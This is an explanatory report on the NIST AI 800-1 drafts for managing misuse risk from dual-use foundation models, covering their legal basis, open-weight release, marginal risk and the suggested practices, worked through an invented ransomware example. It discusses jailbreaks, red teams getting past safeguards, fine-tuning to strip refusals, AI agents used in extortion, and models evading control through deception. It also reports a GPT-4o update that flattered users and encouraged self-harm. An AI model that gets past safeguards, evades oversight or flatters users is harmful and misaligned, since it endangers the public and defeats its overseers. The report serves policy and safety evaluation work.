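# NIST AI 800-1: the draft US guidance on misuse risk from dual-use foundation models

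## What the guidance was and why NIST wrote it

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is US government guidance for organizations that build large, general-purpose AI models. It concerns misuse risk, the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The main examples are developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, conducting offensive cyber operations, and generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It does not cover accidents, bias or factual errors. The government released two drafts for public comment, the first in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025.

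The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. It is not a regulator, and it does not license AI models or fine their developers. The drafts came from a small body within NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024), the government created the institute to carry out priorities in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 also made it the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary tests of frontier models, before and after release (The White House, 2024). The office that wrote the guidance therefore also dealt directly with the companies most likely to use it.

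### What a voluntary guideline can and cannot require

A NIST guideline of this kind is advice, so a developer who ignored either of the two drafts broke no rule. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), set out seven objectives and described each as "an aspirational outcome". It listed "suggested" practices under the objectives and accepted that a given practice might not suit every context. Developers could take another route, but the institute then wanted a similar level of documentation and a rationale for why the alternative worked at least as well. The institute's second draft, published under the same title in 2025, put the word "voluntary" in its opening sentence and let developers meet the objectives in whatever manner they "deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk.

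Two provisions elsewhere gave the guidance a little more weight than that. The executive order required companies building potential dual-use foundation models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and it tied those tests to the guidance that NIST was to write. This duty did not require companies to adopt NIST's practices or reach any particular level of safety. The 2024 memorandum covered federal agencies that develop and publicly release models trained substantially on biological or chemical data. Once the institute had published its chemical and biological safety guidance, the White House expected those agencies, but not private developers, to build it into their own work "as appropriate and feasible".

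### The legal basis

The institute wrote the first draft because the president had told the Commerce Department to produce something like it. The White House issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", to conduct red-teaming tests. Subparagraph (A) widened the task beyond red-teaming to guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of these models, and most of AI 800-1 is based on that wider wording. The section excluded AI that forms part of a national security system.

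The second draft has a further basis in section 3.3(e)(ii) of the memorandum of October 2024. There The White House addressed the institute by name and gave it 180 days, which ran to 22 April 2025, to issue guidance on how to test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models. The guidance had to cover:

- how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons or to automated cyber operations;
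- how to address societal risks such as the harassment or impersonation of individuals;
- how to develop measures against malicious use, and how to test whether they work;
- how to apply risk management from before development through to release.

Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a law firm's summary, linked this task directly to the July draft, which the new guidance had to build on. The list also helps explain why the second draft added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

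The guidance had a basis in statute as well as in presidential directives. Both drafts cite the National AI Initiative Act, and the official notices that opened the two consultations cite 15 U.S.C. 272, which sets out NIST's functions. The statutory basis matters because only Congress can repeal a statute, whereas a president can withdraw an executive order at will. Executive Order 14110 was withdrawn on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

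### Which models count

The institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from section 3(k) of the order. A model has to meet all of these conditions:

- it learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, so people need not label every example);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
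- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the country's economic security, or public health or safety.

The White House gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. It added that a model still meets the definition even if users receive it with technical safeguards meant to block the unsafe capabilities.

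The words "could be easily modified" extend the definition to what others could readily make a model do after its release. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can decide whether customers may fine-tune it, but once the public can download the model, anyone may try, including people who want to strip out its refusals or train it on dangerous material. Assessing a downloadable model only as released therefore leaves out part of what the definition covers. The order's definitions do not include a measure of "easily", so which models are covered depends a good deal on how much skill, data and computing power one thinks a malicious user has.

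The parameter floor is a cruder test. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, read "tens of billions" as 10 billion and conceded that this was a poor cutoff. Many highly capable downloadable models were already smaller, and better architectures and training methods let newer small models match older large ones. The order's reporting duty was based in the interim on training computation instead, with a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The floor also excludes some models that could cause harms the guidance covers. In the first draft, the institute listed abusive imagery among the harms to manage but noted that some smaller image generators, which people can also misuse,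 were out of scope.

### API access and released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are also public. Developers can instead offer access through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests to servers run by the developer or a host and receive answers. The user doesn't receive the weights, and the operator can log, filter or refuse requests, close an account, or replace the model with another version.

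NTIA described several effects of publishing a model's weights. People can customize the model beyond anything the developer intended, with far less knowledge, money and computing power than they would need to train a new one. This lets a hospital adapt a model to its own records, but it also lets an attacker remove safeguards. The developer no longer knows who is using the model or for what, and cannot recall it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but people who already have them can pass them on. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Finally, users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, which helps protect confidentiality in fields like healthcare and finance but also limits anyone's ability to monitor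 misuse.

Models offered through an API can also be misused. Users "jailbreak" them with prompts that get around their refusals, and some developers allow fine-tuning through the API, which can weaken safeguards. According to NTIA, an API operator can use countermeasures, such as moderating the data that users send in or mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning data, that do not reliably work once the weights are public. A developer can also choose an option between API access and public weights, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages so that problems show up before the next step. Licences can forbid harmful uses, though NTIA noted that they can be hard to enforce.

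### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Suppose a new model can explain how to pick a common door lock. If books, videos and last year's models explain it just as well, the new model's marginal risk for that task is close to zero, even though its explanation is useful to burglars. If the model could also do something no earlier tool could, such as turn a photograph of any lock into a working key design, the extra burglaries would count as marginal risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute included this concept in the scope of the second draft, which applied the guidance to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

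NTIA had already made the concept central to its own report, which it wrote under a separate section of the same executive order. The report came out on 30 July 2024, four days after the first draft, and drew on 332 public comments. Its question was whether the government should restrict the publication of weights. To count as marginal, a risk or benefit had to meet three conditions:

1. It differs in magnitude between models with widely available weights and comparable models without them.
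2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above what models already in circulation make possible. NTIA considered this most relevant to policies that would restrict the release of weights, since such a policy does little about copies that people already hold.

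NTIA's test is narrower than the one in the second draft because it covers only the risk added by publishing a model's weights, while the institute's covers the risk added by the model itself. A new model available only through an API could therefore carry a large marginal risk under the institute's test and none under NTIA's.

The choice of baseline also matters a great deal, because if each release is compared only with what is already downloadable, a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in danger without any one step appearing significant. NTIA recognized part of this problem, and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model. It used the test to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It gave considerable weight to the benefits of open models,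 including wider participation in research, less concentration of the market in a few large developers, and safety work by academics and non-profits who have no model of their own to study.

In mid-2024, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than public sources on the internet did, but that future models might. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence through research, by encouraging standards and, where appropriate, by compelling audits and disclosures. It also recommended that the government evaluate that evidence, including by tracking how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and be ready to restrict access or take other measures if the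 risks grew. NTIA acknowledged that proof that a model's weights were too dangerous to publish might arrive only after publication, because researchers mostly study models that are already out.

In the two Commerce Department documents, NTIA advised the government against mandatory restrictions for the time being, while the AI Safety Institute advised developers on what to consider before releasing a model, whatever the release method.

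### The two consultations

The institute released the first draft on the last day of the order's 270-day limit, and the second five days before the order's revocation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110 |
| 26 July 2024 | The AI Safety Institute releases the first draft |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA publishes its report on open weights |
| 9 September 2024 | Comments on the first draft close |
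| 24 October 2024 | President Biden issues the National Security Memorandum |
| 15 January 2025 | The AI Safety Institute releases the second draft |
| 15 March 2025 | Comments on the second draft close |

NIST formally invited the first round of comments in its *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 8 August 2024. Commenters had about a month to respond and could choose whether to answer NIST's five questions. NIST asked how the guidance could better address the way misuse risk depends on how a developer releases a model. It also asked about practical obstacles to meeting the objectives, the role of real-world monitoring, the protection of confidential information in documentation, and cooperation between developers and their partners. NIST said it would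 not accept confidential submissions and would post all relevant comments online.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded to the first draft, according to NIST's announcement of the second, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second comment period lasted two months. Its notice, NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), listed no questions and cited the executive order and the NIST statute as its authority, without mentioning the memorandum.

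## What the July 2024 draft asked developers to do

The first draft covered a model's whole life, from the estimates a developer makes before training to the incident reports it files after release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute divided the draft's seven objectives into 21 practices, each with recommendations and suggested records. The draft left developers to decide how much risk was too much and which tests, if any, a model had to pass. They would write down their reasoning and act on the results.

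### Four layers of guidance

An objective is an outcome to aim for, such as anticipating how people might misuse a model. A practice is a suggested way to achieve it, such as keeping a list of likely attackers and what they want to do. The recommendations under each practice describe what usually makes it work. Documentation is information the developer could share with the public or selected parties to show whether and how it carried out the practice, and what effect the practice had.

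The institute said that a practice "may not be appropriate for all contexts," but the objectives still applied. A developer might decide, for instance, that paying outsiders to find flaws made no sense for its model, but the institute still wanted it to find some way to learn about misuse after release. The institute asked organizations to consider all seven objectives together and to reassess which practices matter most at each stage of a model's life. It also admitted that following every practice would not guarantee that a developer could prevent misuse.

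The suggested records give a quick picture of the work involved.

| Objective | Practices | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse risk | 1.1 to 1.3 | Threat profiles and the reasons for choosing them; an impact assessment for each; capability estimates from before training and measurements from after it |
| 2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk | 2.1 and 2.2 | Risk thresholds; a roadmap of protections and fallback steps |
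| 3. Manage the risks of model theft | 3.1 to 3.3 | Evidence on the risk of theft; the resulting risk assessments; a summary of security measures |
| 4. Measure the risk of misuse | 4.1 and 4.2 | Test methods in enough detail to reproduce them; the red team's goal, members, resources, strategies and results |
| 5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deployment | 5.1 to 5.3 | Access, risks and safeguards for each deployment; the basis for deciding that the risk was within the thresholds |
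| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse | 6.1 to 6.5 | Monitoring methods; the incident response process; policies on staff reports, outside research and bounties |
| 7. Provide appropriate transparency | 7.1 to 7.3 | Public transparency reports; a list of who receives further information; the incident reporting process |

An example shows how the practices fit together. Suppose a company is planning a model that it expects to be good at programming and worries that criminals will use it to break into company networks and hold files to ransom. The example and its figures are invented and do not come from the institute.

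### Estimating misuse before training

The developer first lists threat profiles (Practice 1.1). Each profile names a threat actor, the malicious task the actor might accomplish with the model, and the relevant "capabilities of concern", which could enable someone to seriously harm public safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted developers to consider known misuse risks where relevant, and suggested that outside experts look for gaps in the list, experimenting freely with the model if necessary. The developer records the main profiles, why it thinks they are comprehensive enough, and how experts contributed. Alongside this recommendation, the institute cited the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Magic.

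In the example, the threat actor is a ransomware group with a few moderately skilled members. Its task is to break into the networks of mid-sized companies, steal their files and encrypt the originals. The capabilities of concern are finding exploitable flaws in software and carrying out the many steps of an intrusion with little supervision.

Real attacks since 2024 have come close to this profile. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns* (2025), one attacker used an AI coding agent to extort at least 17 organizations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent scanned networks, harvested login details, built malware and analysed the stolen data to work out how much ransom to demand. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) describes an attack on a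 group of British schools in September 2026. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a person had set the goals and an AI model had done much of the mechanical work.

Under Practice 1.2, the developer assesses the potential impact of each profile. The developer assumes that the actor succeeds in misusing the model and estimates how much this would increase the scale of the activity, reduce its cost or make it more effective. This is in effect an estimate of the model's marginal risk. The developer also estimates how often actors would try, and considers defences outside the model that would prevent the harm no matter how cheap or easy the model made the attack. For example, good offline backups reduce the damage when an attacker encrypts files, but not when the attacker steals them.

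The first draft contains no formula for this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible method, which it applies to nine kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, the method multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The paper compares AI-assisted attackers with attackers who used little or no AI. The institute's comparison is stricter because it assumes attackers can already use the models available.

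Say that 20 ransomware groups each attempt 50 attacks a year with their present tools, that 4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The groups then do $40 million of damage a year. The developer expects its model to take over tasks that fill a fifth of their working time. In an appendix to the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute worked out the effect of exactly that saving: if each attack takes 80% as long as before, a group can attempt 25% more of them, assuming perfect efficiency. The developer also expects the success rate to rise to 5%. The new total is

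20 groups × 62.5 attempts × 0.05 × $1 million = $62.5 million a year,

so the model adds $22.5 million. Either change alone would have added $10 million. Together they add more than $20 million because the groups make more attempts and each attempt is also likelier to succeed.

The institute warned in the same appendix that real effects are unlikely to be so regular. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, which would lower the total, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which would raise it. Experts also disagree about the inputs. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one attack scenario, the estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

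Under Practice 1.3, the developer forecasts what a model will be able to do before building it. The developer finds similar models whose capabilities of concern have already been measured, compares their characteristics with those of the planned model, and estimates how the new one will perform. It also judges how far to trust the forecast, given how different the models are and how complete the existing tests were. If a significant risk remains possible, the institute suggested relying less on forecasts and measuring capabilities at intervals during development. The developer keeps its early estimates with the later measurements so that anyone reading the records can check how accurate the forecasts were. In the ransomware case, the $22.5 million figure depends on such a forecast, because nobody can yet test whether the model saves criminals a fifth of their time.

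### Deciding how much risk is too much

Under Practice 2.1, the developer sets a risk threshold for each threat profile, which is the level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable. According to Murray and colleagues, most AI companies instead set capability thresholds, adopting certain protections when tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. A capability threshold is easier to apply because a test result can settle whether the model has crossed it. However, it does not help the company judge whether the protections reduce the danger enough, because that requires some estimate of the harm that remains.

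Developers choose their own risk thresholds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked them to weigh a model's potential benefits against its misuse risks, consider their legal obligations, and keep refining the thresholds as circumstances change, for example when expected benefits increase. A company could therefore tolerate more risk because its product had become more valuable and still follow the practice. The main check on this is that developers document their thresholds, which others may get to see.

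Under Practice 2.2, developers write a roadmap for the planned model and its later versions. They set goals and dates for security and safeguards, and state what they will do if the risk becomes unacceptable before those protections are ready. The plan has to be realistic about their technical limits and resources.

Suppose the developer in the ransomware case sets its threshold at $10 million of added damage a year. The forecast of $22.5 million is well above that, so the roadmap has to include safeguards against cyber misuse. The developer sets a date by which the safeguards must work and commits to postponing the launch if they do not.

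### Preventing theft before development continues

The institute defined model theft to include taking the weights or code, taking other information that would substantially help someone recreate the model, and bypassing access controls to use the model without permission. API safeguards don't apply to a thief who has the weights.

Under Practice 3.1, the developer assesses how likely each relevant actor is to steal the model, given the actor's resources, motives, tactics and sophistication. The institute recommended considering insiders too, and suggested hiring specialists to try to break in. Practice 3.3 covers protections, including limits on which employees can access the weights, controls that stop anyone from copying large amounts of data out of the company, and defences against extraction attacks, in which an outsider reconstructs part of a model from its responses. The developer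 increases security in proportion to the risk and to how important secrecy is to controlling it.

Practice 3.2 is the most demanding of the three. Before developing a model with greater capabilities of concern, the developer should combine its forecast of those capabilities with the probability of theft and compare the result with its threshold. If the risk is too high, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it has the risk of theft under control. Under the objective, a developer that relies on keeping a model confidential to prevent misuse should also build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. A company that followed this advice might give up months of work and a commercial lead because of two estimates that it could not easily verify.

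The ransomware group probably could not break into a well-defended AI company, but it might bribe an employee or buy a copy of the weights from a more skilled thief. Suppose the developer puts the chance of the weights reaching such groups at 60%. Multiplying this by $22.5 million gives expected damage of $13.5 million a year, which is over the threshold, so the developer postpones training. It tightens staff access, adds controls on outgoing data and has outside specialists test its defences again. If it can then justify an estimate of 10%, the expected damage falls to $2.25 million a year and training can begin.

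### Capability tests and red teams

Once a model exists, the developer can measure what it could previously only forecast. For Practice 4.1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended either measuring the capabilities of concern directly or finding substitutes that allow sufficiently reliable inferences about them. It described several substitutes:

- The developer can compare the new model with a proxy model, an existing one whose misuse risks are known. If the two perform similarly across a broad range of tests, the results for the older model may be good enough. If the comparison is inconclusive or suggests significant risk, the developer tests the new model's capabilities of concern separately.
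- It can use proxy tasks that are safe to run but similar enough to the dangerous task to be informative.
- It can begin with cheap tests, such as automated ones on tasks easier than the real thing. A model that fails these may well lack the dangerous capability. If the model does well or the results are unclear, the developer moves on to more expensive and precise tests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 study of OpenAI's model gpt-oss, uses the same reasoning. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at cyberattacks and tested it in simulated computer networks. They treated poor performance as strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to attack autonomously, but did not treat good performance as proof of a highly dangerous capability. They also left out the specially trained model's results on hacking puzzles from school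 and college competitions, because it had seen those puzzles in training. The institute had warned about such overlap between training and test data, and had asked developers to avoid it and to measure any that remained.

The institute also recommended testing the model in something close to its most capable form. Someone with the weights could connect the model to other software and spend time improving its results, so the developer should test systems reasonably optimized for the task. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should explicitly account for the resulting uncertainty.

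For the ransomware profile, the developer might start with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and find hidden text. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in the second draft's cyber appendix that these puzzles are smaller and simpler than real systems and are designed to be solvable. If the model does well, the developer could therefore move to a simulated company network and measure how much of an intrusion the model completes alone. The developer could also measure how much time the model saves a moderately skilled person, which would test the forecast of one fifth.

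Practice 4.2 covers whether attackers could get past the safeguards and use these capabilities. Before concluding that an actor is unlikely to be able to misuse the model, the developer should verify that a red team with adequate resources has tried in realistic conditions and failed. The institute wanted the team to consist of outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer and have no incentives that conflict with finding problems. The developer should set the team's goal in advance, reward the team for reaching it, and give the team at least as much information about the system as an attacker would have. It might also waive its terms of service for the team and cover their legal liability.

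Much of the practice concerns differences between the red team and real attackers. The developer compares the two in expertise, time and resources, and takes any gap into account when interpreting the results. It can make up for a gap by giving the red team extra access or an easier task, or by splitting a complex task into parts. It also considers each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the code and weights, and finds the lowest level at which the team succeeds. Finally, it states how long the results should remain valid, because attackers can use any method of bypassing the safeguards that later becomes public.

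A ransomware group may spend months on a method that looks profitable. If the developer has time for only three weeks of red-teaming, it could compensate by letting the testers start from inside the simulated network. Suppose the testers get past the API safeguards in a quarter of their attempts and succeed every time they have the weights. The developer can then claim only that the safeguards reduce the damage, and must show by how much, because the results don't support a claim that the group is unlikely to be able to misuse the model.

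### The decision to deploy

Objective 5 covers any step that gives more people access to a model or gives existing users more control over it. For each proposed deployment, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to assess what level of access a malicious actor could get and how this would affect the risk (Practice 5.1). It wanted the assessment to cover fine-tuning through an API and release of the weights, both of which can limit the developer's later options.

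Practice 5.2 is to put in place safeguards proportionate to the risk, and an appendix lists examples. During training, the developer can remove dangerous material from the data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests, or use methods that make those refusals harder to undo with later fine-tuning. After training, it can run software that detects and blocks suspicious requests, or open the model to a small group first and widen access gradually. For more severe risks, it might restrict the model to the people who build and evaluate it, and log their use or require two employees to be present. The last entry in the appendix, for cases where no available safeguard is sufficient, is to change the development plan substantially or not build the model. The institute also told developers to obtain reliable evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it to prevent misuse of meaningful capabilities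 of concern.

The developer then decides whether to deploy the model (Practice 5.3), without needing outside approval. It should deploy only if the remaining risk is within its own tolerance, and otherwise modify, delay or cancel the deployment. The institute suggested leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the maximum the developer will accept, because after a release attackers keep learning how to improve the model and evade its safeguards. It recommended a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but did not suggest a size.

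In the ransomware case, suppose that stopping three quarters of the attempts also prevents three quarters of the added damage. About $5.6 million a year remains, which is within the $10 million threshold but slightly above the $5 million limit the developer set to leave a margin. The developer therefore postpones the public launch and first releases the model to businesses whose identity it has checked. It improves the safeguards and arranges another round of red-teaming before it reconsiders a public launch.

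### Monitoring and outside researchers

The draft asked developers to monitor their APIs, websites and other distribution channels for misuse after release, while protecting users' privacy (Practice 6.1). Because people cannot read every conversation, it suggested a tiered system in which automated filters flag suspicious cases for staff to review. Developers were to keep checking whether the filters missed anything, for example by having a red team try to avoid detection. They were also to ask other companies that offer the model to monitor their own channels and report back regularly.

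Practice 6.2 is to have an incident response plan. The developer decides in advance who is responsible, prepares for plausible new kinds of misuse, and considers holding drills. In the ransomware case, a filter might flag a business account that has begun scanning large numbers of unrelated networks. A reviewer finds that someone has taken over the account, suspends it, and alerts the cloud company that also hosts the model. The developer then uses the incident to improve its filters and correct its estimate of how often criminals try to use the model.

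The remaining practices under this objective help people inside and outside the company report problems. The company should protect and reward employees and contractors who raise concerns about misuse, and have a formal process for dealing with those concerns promptly (Practice 6.3). The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommended a legal safe harbor for outside researchers (Practice 6.4). A researcher who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to send it the kind of request a criminal would, which may violate the terms of service. Under the safe harbor, the developer publicly commits not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its policy for disclosing flaws. The developer could also give vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

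Practice 6.5 adds bounties, which are payments for finding and reporting flaws under the same policy. Software companies have long used them to encourage people to report security holes instead of exploiting or selling them. In the illustrative case, a researcher finds a wording that gets intrusion requests past the filters, reports it privately and is paid. The developer fixes the problem, but it also needs to check whether the discovery affects the estimate it used to make its deployment decision.

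### Transparency reports and incident reports

Under Practice 7.1, the developer publishes regular transparency reports and updates them, for instance with each major version of the model. A report covers the methods and results of pre-deployment tests, the safeguards on each distribution channel, relevant information about the training data, and the company's internal process for deciding on deployment. It also lists steps that businesses building on the model should take to manage misuse risk. The draft limits disclosures that could endanger public safety or make a safeguard ineffective. The ransomware developer could therefore describe its simulated network and the red team's success rate, but would leave out the wording that got past the filters.

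Practice 7.2 goes further, asking the developer to regularly share how it pursued all the objectives, possibly with a smaller audience, in at least as much detail as the documentation lists call for. The developer chooses the recipients, who should be independent of development and deployment and able to hold the company to account, for example by publicly revealing weaknesses in its risk management. Outside scrutiny matters because the developer sets its own thresholds and makes its own deployment decisions. Someone who can compare the red-team results, the threshold and the final decision is much better placed to notice that a company has relaxed its standards to meet a launch date.

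Finally, the developer reports incidents and hazards to AI incident databases, which collect cases of harm from many companies (Practice 7.3). It defines which misuse events to report, verifies them, and submits them in a common machine-readable format. A report on the hijacked business account would let other developers look for the same pattern in their own systems.

### What the institute conceded about measurement

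Before presenting any of the objectives, the U.S. AI Safety Institute listed seven difficulties in identifying and measuring misuse risk:

1. Foundation models are useful in so many fields that developers struggle to anticipate all the ways in which people might misuse them.
2. Performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about another, even if the tasks seem related. A cheap test may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.
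3. More data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but their relationship to any particular risk is uncertain.
4. It is often unclear how a measured capability relates to real harm. An attack may also require equipment or a means of distribution, attackers may already have better tools, and existing controls may matter more than the model does.
5. Developers lack effective ways to evaluate whether safeguards are adequate in real-world conditions.
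6. Some assessments depend on scarce experts and closely guarded information, especially for chemical and biological weapons.
7. Evaluators cannot easily imitate attackers, who may have more time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge. Realistic imitation can also be too dangerous or unethical to attempt.

These difficulties affect nearly every step in the ransomware case. The developer can draw conclusions only about the threat profiles on its list, so good results for ransomware are not evidence about a type of fraud it left out. Its decision to postpone training depended on a forecast, and the institute offered no precise way to make one. Even if the red team had failed completely, the developer could not have been sure that a criminal group with more time would fail too. A lack of expertise is less of a problem here than it would be for biological weapons, because many specialists outside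 government know how ransomware groups work.

The fourth difficulty, and the most serious for the numerical estimates, is that a developer cannot infer harm directly from a test score. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that test scores reveal little about whether criminals will adopt a capability or how much damage they will do with it. Their example was phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre found no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group, however, saw attacks drop suddenly when a provider of free web domains shut down. The difficulty of writing emails had probably not been holding criminals back. This evidence is now old, and the extortion of 17 organizations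 described by Help Net Security shows that criminals have since found more damaging uses for AI, but the example still illustrates the difficulty.

A developer's conclusions can also change without any change in the model. If 40 ransomware groups were active instead of 20, all the damage figures would double, and the remaining risk after safeguards would rise from about $5.6 million to about $11.3 million. The model would then be over the threshold, even with the same test results and filters. A developer in this position would do better to publish a range and explain which assumptions matter most than to rely on a single figure.

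The fifth difficulty is hard to reconcile with Practice 5.2. The institute wanted developers to have reliable evidence that a safeguard worked before they depended on it, but conceded that the field lacked effective techniques for producing such evidence. A strict reading of this requirement would rule out many deployments of models with dangerous capabilities, while a loose one would let a developer count a few weeks of red-teaming as sufficient. The institute did not indicate where between these two readings the standard should lie.

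The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to provide technical guidance where it existed and to label the other practices "aspirational", a word the institute had applied only to the objectives. In a footnote to the second draft, the institute acknowledged that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully given the state of the science, and that in those cases the practices might mainly help developers make progress towards them.

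## How the July 2024 draft treated developers who release weights

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft covered open-weight models in a few recommendations on testing, deployment and monitoring, in part of an appendix and in an endnote, but had no chapter on them. The glossary lists "public release of the model weights" as a distribution channel, alongside access through an API or another company's product. Publishing weights therefore counted as deployment, and the objective on deployment applied to it in full.

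### Release as a form of deployment

Under Objective 5, a developer should adequately manage the risk of misuse, and at least bring it within its own tolerance, before launching a model through an API or releasing its weights. The institute did not set a lower tolerance for releasing weights or list capabilities that would rule out such a release. A developer that finds the risk too high could choose a more limited release, such as an API.

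The draft begins to distinguish between open and closed releases in Recommendation 5.1.2, which covers the access a malicious actor could get. The institute warned that sharing the weights "can significantly limit options" for monitoring misuse and responding to it. A developer assessing an open release therefore can't count on detecting criminals and closing their accounts, so the estimated risk is higher than for a closed release of the same model.

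*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

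The institute did not say that open releases need a larger margin of safety, but its reasons for leaving a margin suggest that they do, since attackers have unlimited time to improve a model they have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, explicitly calls for more cautious limits on open-weight models because most protections that depend on controlling deployment are no longer available.

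### Testing what an attacker could do with the weights

Under Recommendation 4.1.6, every developer should assess what an attacker could achieve with a model's weights and the ability to connect the model to other tools. The assessment shows what could happen if a company's private weights were stolen, or what anyone could do with published weights from the day of release.

The institute wanted these tests to use systems "reasonably optimized" for the task, but this part of the draft did not mention fine-tuning. The omission is surprising because being able to retrain a model freely is one of the main advantages of having its weights. A developer could follow the wording by writing good prompts and adding software tools, and still underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Casper and colleagues think evaluators need to test deliberately modified versions of a model to judge the risks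 of releasing it openly. OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss this way.

Recommendation 4.2.8 is that developers identify the lowest level of access at which a red team succeeds. The same result can support opposite decisions. If the team succeeds only with the weights, a company with good security may reasonably launch an API, but a company that plans to publish the weights has learned that its safeguards will not stop an attacker as capable as the red team.

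The next recommendation, to state how long red-team results should remain valid, is also harder to follow for an open release. An API developer can repeat the red-teaming every few months and fix what the team finds. Published weights stay the same while attackers share new methods, so the results would have to hold for as long as people use the model, and nobody can know in advance how long that will be.

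### Monitoring and response after release

The institute titled Practice 6.1 "Where possible, monitor distribution channels for evidence of misuse." The phrase "where possible" matters for open-weight developers, who cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer. In Recommendation 6.1.6, the institute advised developers to consider mechanisms other than direct monitoring, automated detection or tests of the detection systems when malicious actors can avoid monitoring by running the model independently. It did not name any such mechanisms or cite research on them.

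The draft still included recommendation 6.1.4, that a developer ask third parties that distribute the model to monitor their own channels. This could help somewhat. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can look for suspicious requests, and a site that hosts the files can look for versions that their makers advertise for crime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

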